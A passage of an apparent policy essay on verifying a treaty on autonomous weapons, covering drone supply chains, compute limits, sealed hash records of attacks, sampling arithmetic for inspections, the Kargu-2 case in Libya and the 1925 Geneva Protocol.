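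The lists work because anyone who wants tonnes of nerve agent needs tonnes of a few particular ingredients, and an unusual order for one of those is hard to explain away. It also helped that armies kept gas in specialised units, so inspectors learned little about the rest of a country's forces. Chemical companies worried more about their trade secrets, and successfully pressed for limits on what inspectors could see.

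Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, because the world needs too much of it for purifying water and making plastics. Syrian forces used it as a weapon even after Syria had joined the convention. The controls are weakest when ordinary industry also uses enormous quantities of everything a weapon requires.

### A secret programme with tens of thousands of staff

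Biological weapons production is hard for outsiders to recognize at every stage. Germs multiply, so a producer doesn't have to buy tonnes of anything suspicious, and vaccine makers use much the same equipment. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate.

In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Together with military and other institutes, it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people by the late 1980s. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, shared a site with a business that made pesticides and fertiliser. According to Ken Alibek, a former director who later moved to the United States, the plant could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

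American satellites photographed some of these sites but couldn't show what was inside the fermenters. Even an anthrax leak from the plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 didn't settle the question. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, and Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had urged Kissinger to give up germ weapons, found their story plausible when he looked into it in the 1980s. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments learned how big the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989.

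Size alone therefore doesn't make production visible. The Soviet programme employed more people than many shipyards did, but its buildings and equipment had an innocent explanation, which a battleship does not have.

### Following the parts of a drone

Small attack drones can be built quickly, without a large factory or special equipment. Ukraine made an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and more than 2.2 million in 2024, according to the London defence institute RUSI. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues, who studied Ukraine's component industry in late 2025, write that the number of companies making uncrewed systems in the country grew from several dozen to more than 900 in under four years.

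A rival who can't monitor 900 workshops might still be able to monitor their supplies. The table covers the production of a small autonomous drone, from frame to software, with rough judgements of what an outsider could learn at each stage.

| Link | Who makes it | Does civilian demand hide it? | Could a rival count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Many small workshops, mostly with Chinese carbon fibre | Yes | Hardly, except for large aircraft |
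| Motors and magnets | Mostly Chinese factories | Yes, especially electric cars | Total trade only |
| Batteries | Cells from China, with some from South Korea and Taiwan | Yes, especially electric cars | Total trade only |
| Thermal cameras | Chinese and European sensor makers | Partly | Roughly, since there are fewer makers |
| Processors | Chip plants in several countries | Almost completely | No |
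| Training data | Armies that film their attacks, and anyone with a camera | Yes | No |
| Targeting software | Small teams in companies and armies | Yes | No |

Simple parts are the hardest to watch because so many people can make them. Savchii and colleagues estimate that Ukrainian firms supplied about 85 per cent of the airframes in Ukrainian drones, but only 25 per cent of the flight electronics, 14 per cent of the thermal cameras and 12 per cent of the motors. These estimates are approximate because they rely on manufacturers' own reports. The pattern is plausible, though, since frames are easy to make anywhere, while motors and sensors need expensive equipment that relatively few companies have.

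**Motors, magnets and batteries.** China's advantage here is partly price. DroneXL (2026) puts a Chinese motor at around $70 and a Ukrainian equivalent at about $150. The magnets in the Ukrainian motor still come almost entirely from China, and Europe and the United States share this dependence. This reliance on one country looks like the sort of bottleneck an arms inspector would want.

Magnet sales would be a poor guide to drone production because many other products contain the same magnets. The magnets in an electric car weigh a kilogram or two, roughly as much as those in several dozen small drones. A million drones would therefore need about the same amount as 25,000 or 30,000 cars, and China builds more than ten million electric cars and plug-in hybrids a year. Even a large drone programme would hardly be noticeable in that trade. The drones' battery cells are also the same kind used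 in electric cars, as Tollast (2025) points out in *Drones*.

Ukraine's dependence on Chinese parts is hard to measure. FDD (2025), an American think tank, reported that nearly 97 per cent of Ukrainian producers named China as a primary source, and that nearly 89 per cent of drone-related imports by value came from China in the first half of 2024. Defence24 puts the Chinese share of components in Ukrainian drones at about 38 per cent in 2025. These figures can all be right because they measure different things. A motor assembled in Ukraine with Chinese magnets might count as Ukrainian in one calculation, while its magnets count as Chinese imports in another.

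By October 2026 Ukraine had drastically reduced its dependence on Chinese drone parts but still couldn't replace some essential ones at the scale and price it needed, according to Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*. That August it had reportedly obtained an exemption from European Union rules to keep buying Chinese components (CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026)). China can clearly restrict drone production, but that doesn't mean it could tell an outsider how many drones a particular army has, let alone what their software does.

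**Processors.** Every drone of this sort has a flight controller, which reads the motion sensors and turns commands into thrust. Recognising a target takes more computing, usually done by another small computer on board. Tollast reports that automated targeting now runs on the cheap single-board computers that schools and hobbyists buy, although only a small percentage of the drones in Ukraine have it. Counting drones with such computers would give a closer estimate of the number of autonomous drones than counting anything else in the production chain.

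But nobody keeps track of these chips well enough. In a 2024 American survey of 200 companies that Tollast cites, 44 per cent couldn't determine whether their products contained chips from Chinese plants. A foreign inspector would presumably do worse. The computer would also be ambiguous evidence, because terminal guidance needs one too, as in the Ukrainian TFL-1 module that the think tank CFR describes. A state could have a warehouse full of drones with such hardware and still comply with a treaty that requires a person to choose every target.

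States could try to create a visible difference on purpose. The SALT II treaty, which the superpowers signed in 1979, required some bombers that carried cruise missiles to look different from those that didn't. Similarly, the parties to a new treaty could agree to give remotely operated drones only processors too weak to recognise a target, and an army that captured a drone could check its processor. This would be a major sacrifice, though, because the parties would have to give up terminal guidance.

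**Training data and software.** Armies already have plenty of images for training recognition software. By late 2024 a Ukrainian organisation called OCHI had collected about two million hours of drone footage from the front. Crews record such video anyway, to see where they are flying and to prove what they hit, so a rival can't tell from the recording alone whether an army is developing autonomous weapons. Copying the finished software requires no factory, and a technician can load it onto a thousand drones as easily as onto ten.

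The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the similar-looking SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite this case and point out that AI has no comparable method of verification.

### Controls on makers and sellers

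Supporters of a treaty sometimes propose that governments regulate the drone industry like the chemical industry. Companies would declare what they make, check who is buying it and report orders that make no commercial sense, while governments would license exports of sensitive parts. China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for multirotor drones and their components, by an estimate Tollast cites, so a scheme that included China would cover most of that trade.

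China has begun to do some of this alone. Since 18 November 2026 its exporters have needed licences to ship certain drone engines, radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Some of the listed engines go into the Shahed-type drones that Russia assembles in Tatarstan. The measure requires licences rather than banning exports, as Vivdych's *Licensed, not banned* (2026) stresses, so its effect depends on whom Beijing refuses. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China for the measure but said the controls still didn't cover some critical parts.

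Autopilots are also among the controlled items, according to Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026). An autopilot keeps a drone level and on course but, despite its name, doesn't have to select targets. A remotely operated drone needs one just as much.

It is too early to know how the new rules have affected Russian production, but earlier attempts give little reason for confidence. The largest drone maker, the Chinese company DJI, suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept buying its drones through resellers. In June 2024 China reasserted its ban on exporting drone technology for military use, yet its direct drone shipments to Russia in the first half of that year were worth $14.5 million, which Tollast puts at 72 times what Ukraine bought directly. Parts also get past Western controls.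 Vlasiuk has said that parts made in 2025 were still reaching Russia from the United States, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and Switzerland as well as from China, according to the Ukrainian president's website. But he also said that one Dutch company's components had disappeared from the Shaheds after Ukraine worked with manufacturers and foreign police.

That success suggests that such controls would probably do more against armed groups than against armies. A company that learns its part keeps turning up in wreckage can often find the reseller responsible. An armed group that wants a thousand drones has to buy most of the parts from somebody, and a seller who asks questions could delay the group or force it to accept worse parts.

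A large state is a harder case because it or a friendly government can own the factories. Unlike the OPCW, which applies the same lists to every member, China's licensing office applies Chinese policy, and China has reason to use licensing for leverage. In late 2024 Beijing cut off battery supplies to the American drone maker Skydio. A treaty that depended on Chinese export licences would let one party decide how strictly the others had to comply.

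The deeper difference from the chemical industry is that autonomy has no precursor. Nerve agents require ingredients that most chemical products don't, but an autonomous drone differs from one with terminal guidance only in its software. A treaty therefore can't list controlled ingredients for autonomy, as Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons.

### Limits on computing power

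Fujimoto and Benz also suggest limiting the computing power used for military AI. The idea comes from debates about the most capable general-purpose models, which companies train on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that cost billions of dollars and draw as much electricity as a town. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists the attractions for regulators: training requires computing power, and they can quantify it, estimate it in advance and check it afterwards. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a big AI data centre is more like a battleship than a drone is.

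The technical means of checking even the largest models are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing policies assume, without demonstrating, that hardware controls will work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and describe six largely independent ways to check what happens on AI chips, from security features in the chips to interviews with staff. But they designed these methods for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and deliberately did not cover smaller activities.

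That is where the main objection comes in. Recognising a lorry is a much narrower task than answering any question a user might ask, and it needs very little computing. A standard public collection of photographs for teaching software to recognise everyday objects contains about 118,000 training images. Suppose that a small network sees each of them 300 times, and that each viewing takes 100 billion operations. The total comes to

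118,000 × 300 × 100 billion ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is nearly three million times the computation needed for the smaller job, which one high-end AI chip could do in a few hours. A limit low enough to cover that job would also cover universities, hospitals and video game companies, and someone would have to monitor them all.

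The drone also doesn't need a data centre once training is over. In CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, OpenAI's national security chief defends the company's contract with the Pentagon by arguing that it provides models only through the cloud, whereas autonomous systems must do their computing on the device. This is a fair argument about OpenAI's large models, since a jammed drone can't reach a distant server. But it also means that such a drone does its most important computing on the cheap processors that nobody can count.

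The objection is weaker for harder tasks. Software that has to tell a soldier from a farmer with a shovel, or see through deliberate disguises, might need to learn from a much larger model before engineers shrink it to fit on a drone. Software that plans attacks for thousands of weapons at once might run permanently in a data centre. A limit on computing could hold back systems like these, which may be more dangerous than a single drone that hunts lorries. But the threshold would have to keep falling as engineers learn to do more with less computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists such progress among the core difficulties of verification, along with ways of spreading one training run over many small sites. A computing limit could not enforce a general ban on autonomous weapons, because it would miss the simple ones that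 armies already use.

### What outsiders could count

Outsiders can see some of the links reasonably well. They can roughly estimate how many drones a country could build from trade in engines and thermal sensors and from satellite pictures of big assembly plants, such as the one in Tatarstan. Estimates are better for larger weapons. An uncrewed fighter jet or warship takes years to develop, comes from a handful of companies, and is too big to assemble in a small workshop. States that wanted a Washington-style cap on large armed uncrewed aircraft could probably monitor it with satellites and spies, much as the naval powers watched one another's slipways.

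But no stage of production that outsiders can see distinguishes autonomous weapons from remotely operated ones, so a treaty that works through production would have to limit both. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where a technology lies in the dead zone, states may do better to regulate how others use it than whether they have it. They admit, however, that nobody can then respond until the damage is done.

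## Checking compliance before and after an attack

If inspectors cannot tell from the production line which drones are autonomous, they have to examine the finished weapons or find out how an army used them. Many earlier treaties offer no model for this because they have no inspectors.

### How states have checked earlier treaties

In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students worked for two days with Uppsala University's data on arms control agreements. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states say they are doing. At the second, states only report on themselves. At the third, they can raise concerns with one another but have no binding procedure. The lowest level has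 no oversight and contains nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, more than any other level.

The same team counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. But it uses "independent" loosely, since its examples include the SALT, INF and START agreements on nuclear missiles, which Washington and Moscow checked themselves. So the number of treaties with an outside inspectorate like the OPCW, which checks chemical plants, is probably lower than its count.

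A ban can hold without any oversight. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) lists several bans without compliance measures that states regularly respect, such as those on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays can't detect. But armies can easily do without these weapons, so a government loses little if another one cheats. Armies would find autonomous weapons much harder to give up, so cheating would put other governments at a greater disadvantage.

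In *Trust but Quantify*, a second Uppsala team, Wan, Miars and colleagues, tried to measure how thoroughly treaties provide for checking by scoring 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Each score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access carry the most weight. Two variables carry somewhat less: whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them, and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover. The independence of the inspectors and any provision for national technical means count least.

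| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (1992) | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
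| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Germ weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

On average, treaties on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. The team attributes the highest scores to Washington and Moscow having equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other. Agreements with many members tend to have weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. This is discouraging for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would need many members. But the three highest-scoring agreements cover missiles and bombers, which are large and easy to count, so the number of parties may not be the main reason for their high scores.

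The scores describe what a treaty provides for on paper and can't show whether anybody complied. The Seabed Treaty has the lowest score in the table, but nobody is known to have broken it, probably because few governments wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed. The INF Treaty scores almost four times as high, yet it collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. The weights also reflect judgement, and the team's online tool lets users change them. The Antarctic Treaty's low score is odd because its leading members may send observers to any station at any time. A low score can evidently mean that a treaty has few provisions for checking rather than weak ones.

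### Why Iraq kept inspectors out of its palaces

A government that complies with a treaty may still have much to hide from its enemies. Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how this can ruin an inspection regime. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and sent inspectors. Iraq at first concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one, which was discovered only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 Iraq had suspended these programmes, which Saddam planned to resume once the UN lifted its sanctions, but it continued to obstruct the inspectors.

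The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the ones Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and a thorough search would have revealed how his guards protected him. Iraq's Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

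On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites where inspections might have done so. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, and its investigators then found that the weapons programmes had stopped years earlier.

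Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between transparency and security, inspections would have reassured the United States and prevented the war. Their explanation of Iraq's behaviour is convincing, but their claim about the war is more doubtful. Iraq let UN inspectors into presidential palaces in the last months before the war, and the United States invaded anyway. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

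The trade-off is not always this severe. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors inside its own most sensitive factories. The INF Treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower inspections. Inspectors could monitor the exits of a missile plant with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

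Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, says a monitoring tool has "demonstrable control" when both sides can limit what it collects and prove that it collects nothing else. Human inspectors don't offer this control, and may even carry away revealing dust on their shoes. For autonomous weapons, inspectors would need a way to learn whether a person chose the target while learning very little else.

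### Why inspecting software in advance fails

Altmann reports that an American government commission on AI called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann agrees about inspections before an attack but thinks compliance can be verified afterwards.

Suppose an inspector visits an air base and asks to read the software of a small drone with terminal guidance, which steers the drone towards a vehicle its pilot has marked. The army has good reason to refuse, since the software would help an enemy design decoys. Altmann expects armed forces to reject such inspections as far too intrusive.

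If the army agreed anyway, the inspector would have to confirm that the drone could not select a target by itself. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, points out that even clearly written software can be very hard to interpret, and its owner may have deliberately obscured it. Making the drone autonomous might only require flipping a software switch, so the inspector would have to prove that no such switch exists anywhere in the program.

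Even a perfect inspection would soon be out of date, because a technician could load a different version of the software that evening and the inspector would have to start again. Hardware could in principle prevent this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building devices into military systems to report what the systems do or enforce rules on them. If a device only reports, its owner can stop the reporting and break the commitment at any moment. A device that enforces rules could limit what the weapon does in future, but somebody would first have to translate the treaty into rules that a machine can check. Armies also seem unlikely to accept such a device in their weapons if an enemy had helped to design it.

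Gubrud and Altmann hoped in 2013 that tests would reveal a secret programme, because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials. This is plausible for a squadron of uncrewed jets but much less so for small attack drones, since an army at war can run new recognition software during ordinary piloted attacks and compare the software's choices with the pilot's.

### Sealed records of every attack

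Gubrud and Altmann propose checking whether a person ordered an attack, instead of whether the weapon could have attacked alone. Their treaty would require an accountable human to select every target of an uncrewed weapon. Armies would have to store evidence that a human did so, but they could keep it secret until it was no longer dangerous to reveal.

The scheme depends on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but even the slightest change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used method, "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The code is 64 characters long even for an hour of video. Nobody can reconstruct the video from its code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second video with the same code. Somebody who hands over a video's hash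 today can therefore prove next year that the video hasn't changed, without showing it to anyone in the meantime.

The scheme would work as follows:

1. A recorder at the control station stores what the operator saw, the commands given, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The recording runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to attack.
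2. A separate device calculates the recording's hash and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a glass box because its hardware and software are open for everyone to examine.
3. The weapon carries a recorder and a glass box of its own. They register when it fires, and store a hash of the weapon's data.
4. Immediately after the attack, the control station sends its hash and time to the weapon, which stores them as well.
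5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes and times, either in person or over a secure connection. The recordings themselves stay with the army.
6. Some months later, the organisation asks for the recordings of particular attacks, calculates their hashes again and compares them with the ones it collected.

If the hashes match, nobody has altered the recording since the attack. The operator's order must also have come before the weapon's shot, since a later order can't have caused it. The control station's code in the weapon's memory shows that the station and the weapon were in contact. Inspectors can then watch the video to see whether the operator chose the object the weapon hit. A falsely accused state could use the same evidence to clear itself.

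Checking recordings of attacks works best under a strict rule that a person must choose each target. If the treaty only requires an officer to limit the area and duration of an attack, the recording will show someone marking the area on a map, and inspectors will learn little about what happened inside it.

Altmann argues that the technical hurdles are low, because armies already record their remotely controlled attacks and the necessary software is widely used. He thinks the main difficulty is political will. But he also wrote in 2024 that the glass boxes still needed development and testing, and that nobody had systematically studied how to cheat the system.

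The scheme may also reveal military activity through the times stored with the hash codes. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the collected codes would get only "strings of gibberish", which is true of the codes but not of the times. Someone who knew which control station had produced each code could see how often every unit attacks, and perhaps when it is preparing an offensive. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) raises a similar concern about monitoring AI companies, and adds that a government has to consider what a rival's future software might infer from stored data. An army could reduce the risk by delaying the transfer of the times, although inspectors would then have to trust it for longer.

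### Drones that destroy themselves

The original design suits a large drone that fires a missile and flies home. Most small attack drones explode at their target, which destroys any glass box on board. For these weapons, Altmann suggests sending the drone's data to the control station just before the attack and calculating both hashes there.

This also avoids putting an expensive device into a drone that may cost only a few hundred dollars. But the control station then produces all the evidence, and inspectors no longer have a separate record from the weapon to check it against. If jamming cuts the link during the last stretch of the flight, the record can still show which vehicle the pilot marked, but not whether the drone then switched to another one.

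A similar proposal for nuclear warheads depends heavily on the original record being honest. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system in which the United States and Russia would keep a sealed "passport" for each warhead. Every movement or repair would add an entry linked to the previous one, so that nobody could rewrite the history later. A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof would show that each entry obeys the treaty without revealing what it contains. The system combines an American and a Russian hash method, so neither country has to trust the other's. The US State Department saw a demonstration of a prototype in 2023.

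Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that the system relies on accurate data, but argue that both governments have strong reasons to keep their warhead databases accurate. An error could mean losing track of a nuclear bomb, they say, and a second, fake database would be hard to maintain. The argument is much weaker for drones, because an army that uses hundreds of thousands of them a month can lose count of a few thousand without much harm to itself.

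### How many attacks inspectors would have to check

Nobody could watch the recording of every attack in a large war. Gubrud suggests that the treaty organisation might add a quota of routine random checks to its investigations of suspicious cases. It would need fewer of these checks than one might expect.

Suppose 1 per cent of the recorded attacks break the rule. A single random check then has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. Two checks both miss with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. For 300 checks, the probability of finding nothing is

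0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one illegal attack. If a tenth of the attacks are illegal, 29 checks are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is also about 0.05.

| Share of recorded attacks that break the rule | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | About 300 |
| 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 |

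These numbers hardly depend on the size of the war. Three hundred checks work about as well for two million attacks as for 20,000, if the inspectors choose the attacks at random and can recognise an illegal one. But finding one violation doesn't prevent others. If 1 per cent of attacks are illegal in a war with 200,000 recorded attacks a month, there are 2,000 illegal attacks every month, and the inspectors might find only two or three.

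Missing recordings make the calculation less reliable. A treaty would have to treat them as suspicious, because otherwise an army could hide illegal attacks by deleting the recordings. But honest armies also lose recordings, for example when artillery hits a control station. If an honest army loses 2 per cent of its recordings, 300 checks will find six missing on average. If another army loses the same share and deletes a further 1 per cent to hide illegal attacks, the average will be nine. An honest army would have nine or more missing about 15 per cent of the time by chance, so nine missing recordings would be weak evidence of cheating.

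Governments would also have to agree on the number of checks. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that no technical expert had produced either. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Arithmetic can't settle such a dispute, but negotiators can use it to work out how much a concession lowers the chance of finding a violation. If a tenth of all recorded attacks were illegal, three random checks would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one, and seven would have a 52 per cent chance.

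### Attacks without a record and records without an operator

Random checks can find only attacks that the army recorded, however many recordings the inspectors draw. An army that wants to use autonomous weapons secretly has no reason to record those attacks, so it would keep some drones out of its records and launch them without a glass box.

Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation. That is manageable for large aircraft, but Ukraine alone makes millions of small drones. Finding an unregistered one among them would take luck or good intelligence.

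A better way to find unrecorded attacks is to start with the damage. The country under attack could report when and where drones had hit it, and the treaty organisation could pick some of these attacks and ask the attacker for the recordings. Each recording would have to show the right place and target as well as the right time, because at 200,000 attacks a month there would be nearly five every minute, and the attacker could offer a genuine recording of a different one. The sampling arithmetic would then apply to the victim's list, which includes attacks that the attacker never recorded. But the victim could invent attacks or blame the wrong army, so inspectors would also need wreckage or independent footage.

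The other way to cheat is to use an operator who only appears to make the decision. Software could pick a target and send it to a control station, where a soldier presses the button without looking. The recording would be complete, its hash would match, and the order would come before the shot. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person really gave a command. They suggest physical keys for which operators are personally accountable, and controls that require one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it.

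The recordings would still show careless approval, such as the same soldier approving 40 targets in a minute. Outright forgery is harder to detect. The glass box calculates the hash within moments of the attack, so in 2013 a cheat would have had almost no time to fake a video of a person at the controls. Today software can generate convincing video far more quickly, and a glass box will also seal a false recording. Inspectors could visit control stations unannounced and compare the staff they find with the operators named in the records, but few armies would let them in during a war.

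The scheme is therefore much better at proving that an army complied than at catching one determined to cheat. But an army would need many people to keep up a large deception, and one of them might talk.

### What wreckage can reveal

Investigators can collect evidence from the battlefield without the attacker's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that checks on autonomous weapons should concentrate on how armies use them, because building a simple one takes only basic programming skills. Hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves. Armies also lose so many drones that investigators would have plenty to examine. Kallenborn describes several clues, but most have more than one explanation.

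| Clue | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone has no receiver | Nobody could direct it in flight | It was flying to coordinates that people had entered |
| It has no processor designed for AI | It couldn't recognise targets by camera | It used an ordinary processor, or a simpler sensor like the Harpy's |
| It reacted faster than a person could | Software made the decision | A pilot had already marked the target |
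| There were too many drones for the available operators | Software controlled them | They were following preset routes |

Kallenborn considers the lack of a receiver strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously, but a drone like the Shahed can fly on its own to a target that people chose. If a drone has no processor, that can help to clear a suspect. Finding a processor proves little, since terminal guidance may need one too.

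Reaction speed and the number of drones are useful evidence of autonomy when investigators have recordings of the whole attack. Kallenborn notes that preset routes can produce a large formation without much autonomy, so it helps to look for drones that change their behaviour in response to unexpected events. If a hundred drones all turn towards a convoy that has just left a forest, preset routes can't explain it, but a human with a good data link might still have redirected them.

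Flight logs and stored images may answer questions that examining the hardware does not. Investigators can read them most easily on commercial drones, whose parts and software they know. Military drones may be designed to encrypt their data or self-destruct so that the enemy cannot read it. Intercepted orders can also help, but an intelligence service that publishes them may lose its source.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

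The best-known suspected autonomous attack took place in Libya in the spring of 2020. Turkey was supporting the internationally recognised government in Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. As Haftar's troops retreated, drones attacked them and their supply convoys. One of the drones may have been the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using its camera and recognition software.

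The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that the retreating forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the Kargu-2. It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. News outlets around the world took this as the first report of a robot killing people autonomously.

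The panel's wording does not go that far. The "or" does not show which weapons made which attacks, and the sentence on programming describes what the systems could do without establishing that they did it on a particular day. The panel's annex on the Kargu-2 is only an infographic about the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

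Experts read the passage differently. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová published by the Red Cross, reprints two of these readings. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" an autonomous attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously but saw no proof that it had. He also pointed out that rockets and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to tell which weapon killed whom. Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously, though he acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology.

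Kallenborn's clues don't resolve the disagreement. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that remnants found in Libya came from a Kargu-2. But every Kargu-2 has both a receiver and a computer for recognising targets, because it can be used manually or autonomously, so these parts don't show which mode its user chose. The panel published no measurements of reaction times and no count of the drones in any attack. As Kallenborn told a reporter in 2021, a Kargu-2 used autonomously looks exactly like one used manually.

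The circumstances don't show whether the Kargu-2 was used autonomously either. Jamming is the main reason to let a drone attack without an operator, but according to the panel, the Turkish-backed side, which operated the Kargu-2, was jamming Haftar's drones. Its operators may well have had a working link and no need for the autonomous mode. On the other hand, an army might want to try out that mode on a target like a retreating column in open country.

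The panel's task was to monitor the UN arms embargo on Libya, so it had to establish that Turkey had sent the drone there, not who or what had picked the targets. Sealed records might have shown who or what picked them, and Turkey could then have backed up its denial with evidence. But producing the recording of a Kargu-2 attack would also have confirmed that the embargoed weapon was in Libya.

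## Calculating whether compliance pays without an outside inspector

A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to survive many cases like that of the Kargu-2 in Libya, where investigators could not tell whether a soldier or a computer had chosen the targets. It could do so if each government expected to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Political scientists call such an agreement self-enforcing. Morrow points out in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) that the laws of war have to be self-enforcing because countries at war with each other have no higher authority to appeal to.

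### A promise with conditions

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of gas and germs in war, but it provides for no inspectors and doesn't forbid making or storing gas. Zanders (2025) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the French delegate René Viviani had argued at the League of Nations in 1920 that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns and ammunition.

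The parties to the Geneva Protocol agreed "to be bound as between themselves". Zanders reads this as a contract, under which a country attacked with gas could reply with gas, and no party owed restraint to a country that hadn't joined. Many governments made this explicit in reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. France, the Soviet Union and Britain all declared that the Protocol would stop binding them towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains that they had in effect promised only not to use gas first.

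When the United States joined the Geneva Protocol in 1975, it reserved a right to retaliate only with chemical weapons, according to the list of parties in ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925*. It had already given up germ weapons, so it couldn't have threatened to answer a germ attack in kind. Israel's 1969 reservation, published by the United Nations (1971), was much wider. It released Israel from the Protocol towards an enemy state if even irregular groups or individuals operating from that state's territory used gas. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would be risky, because a militia with one home-made drone could end the restraint between two armies that had both complied.

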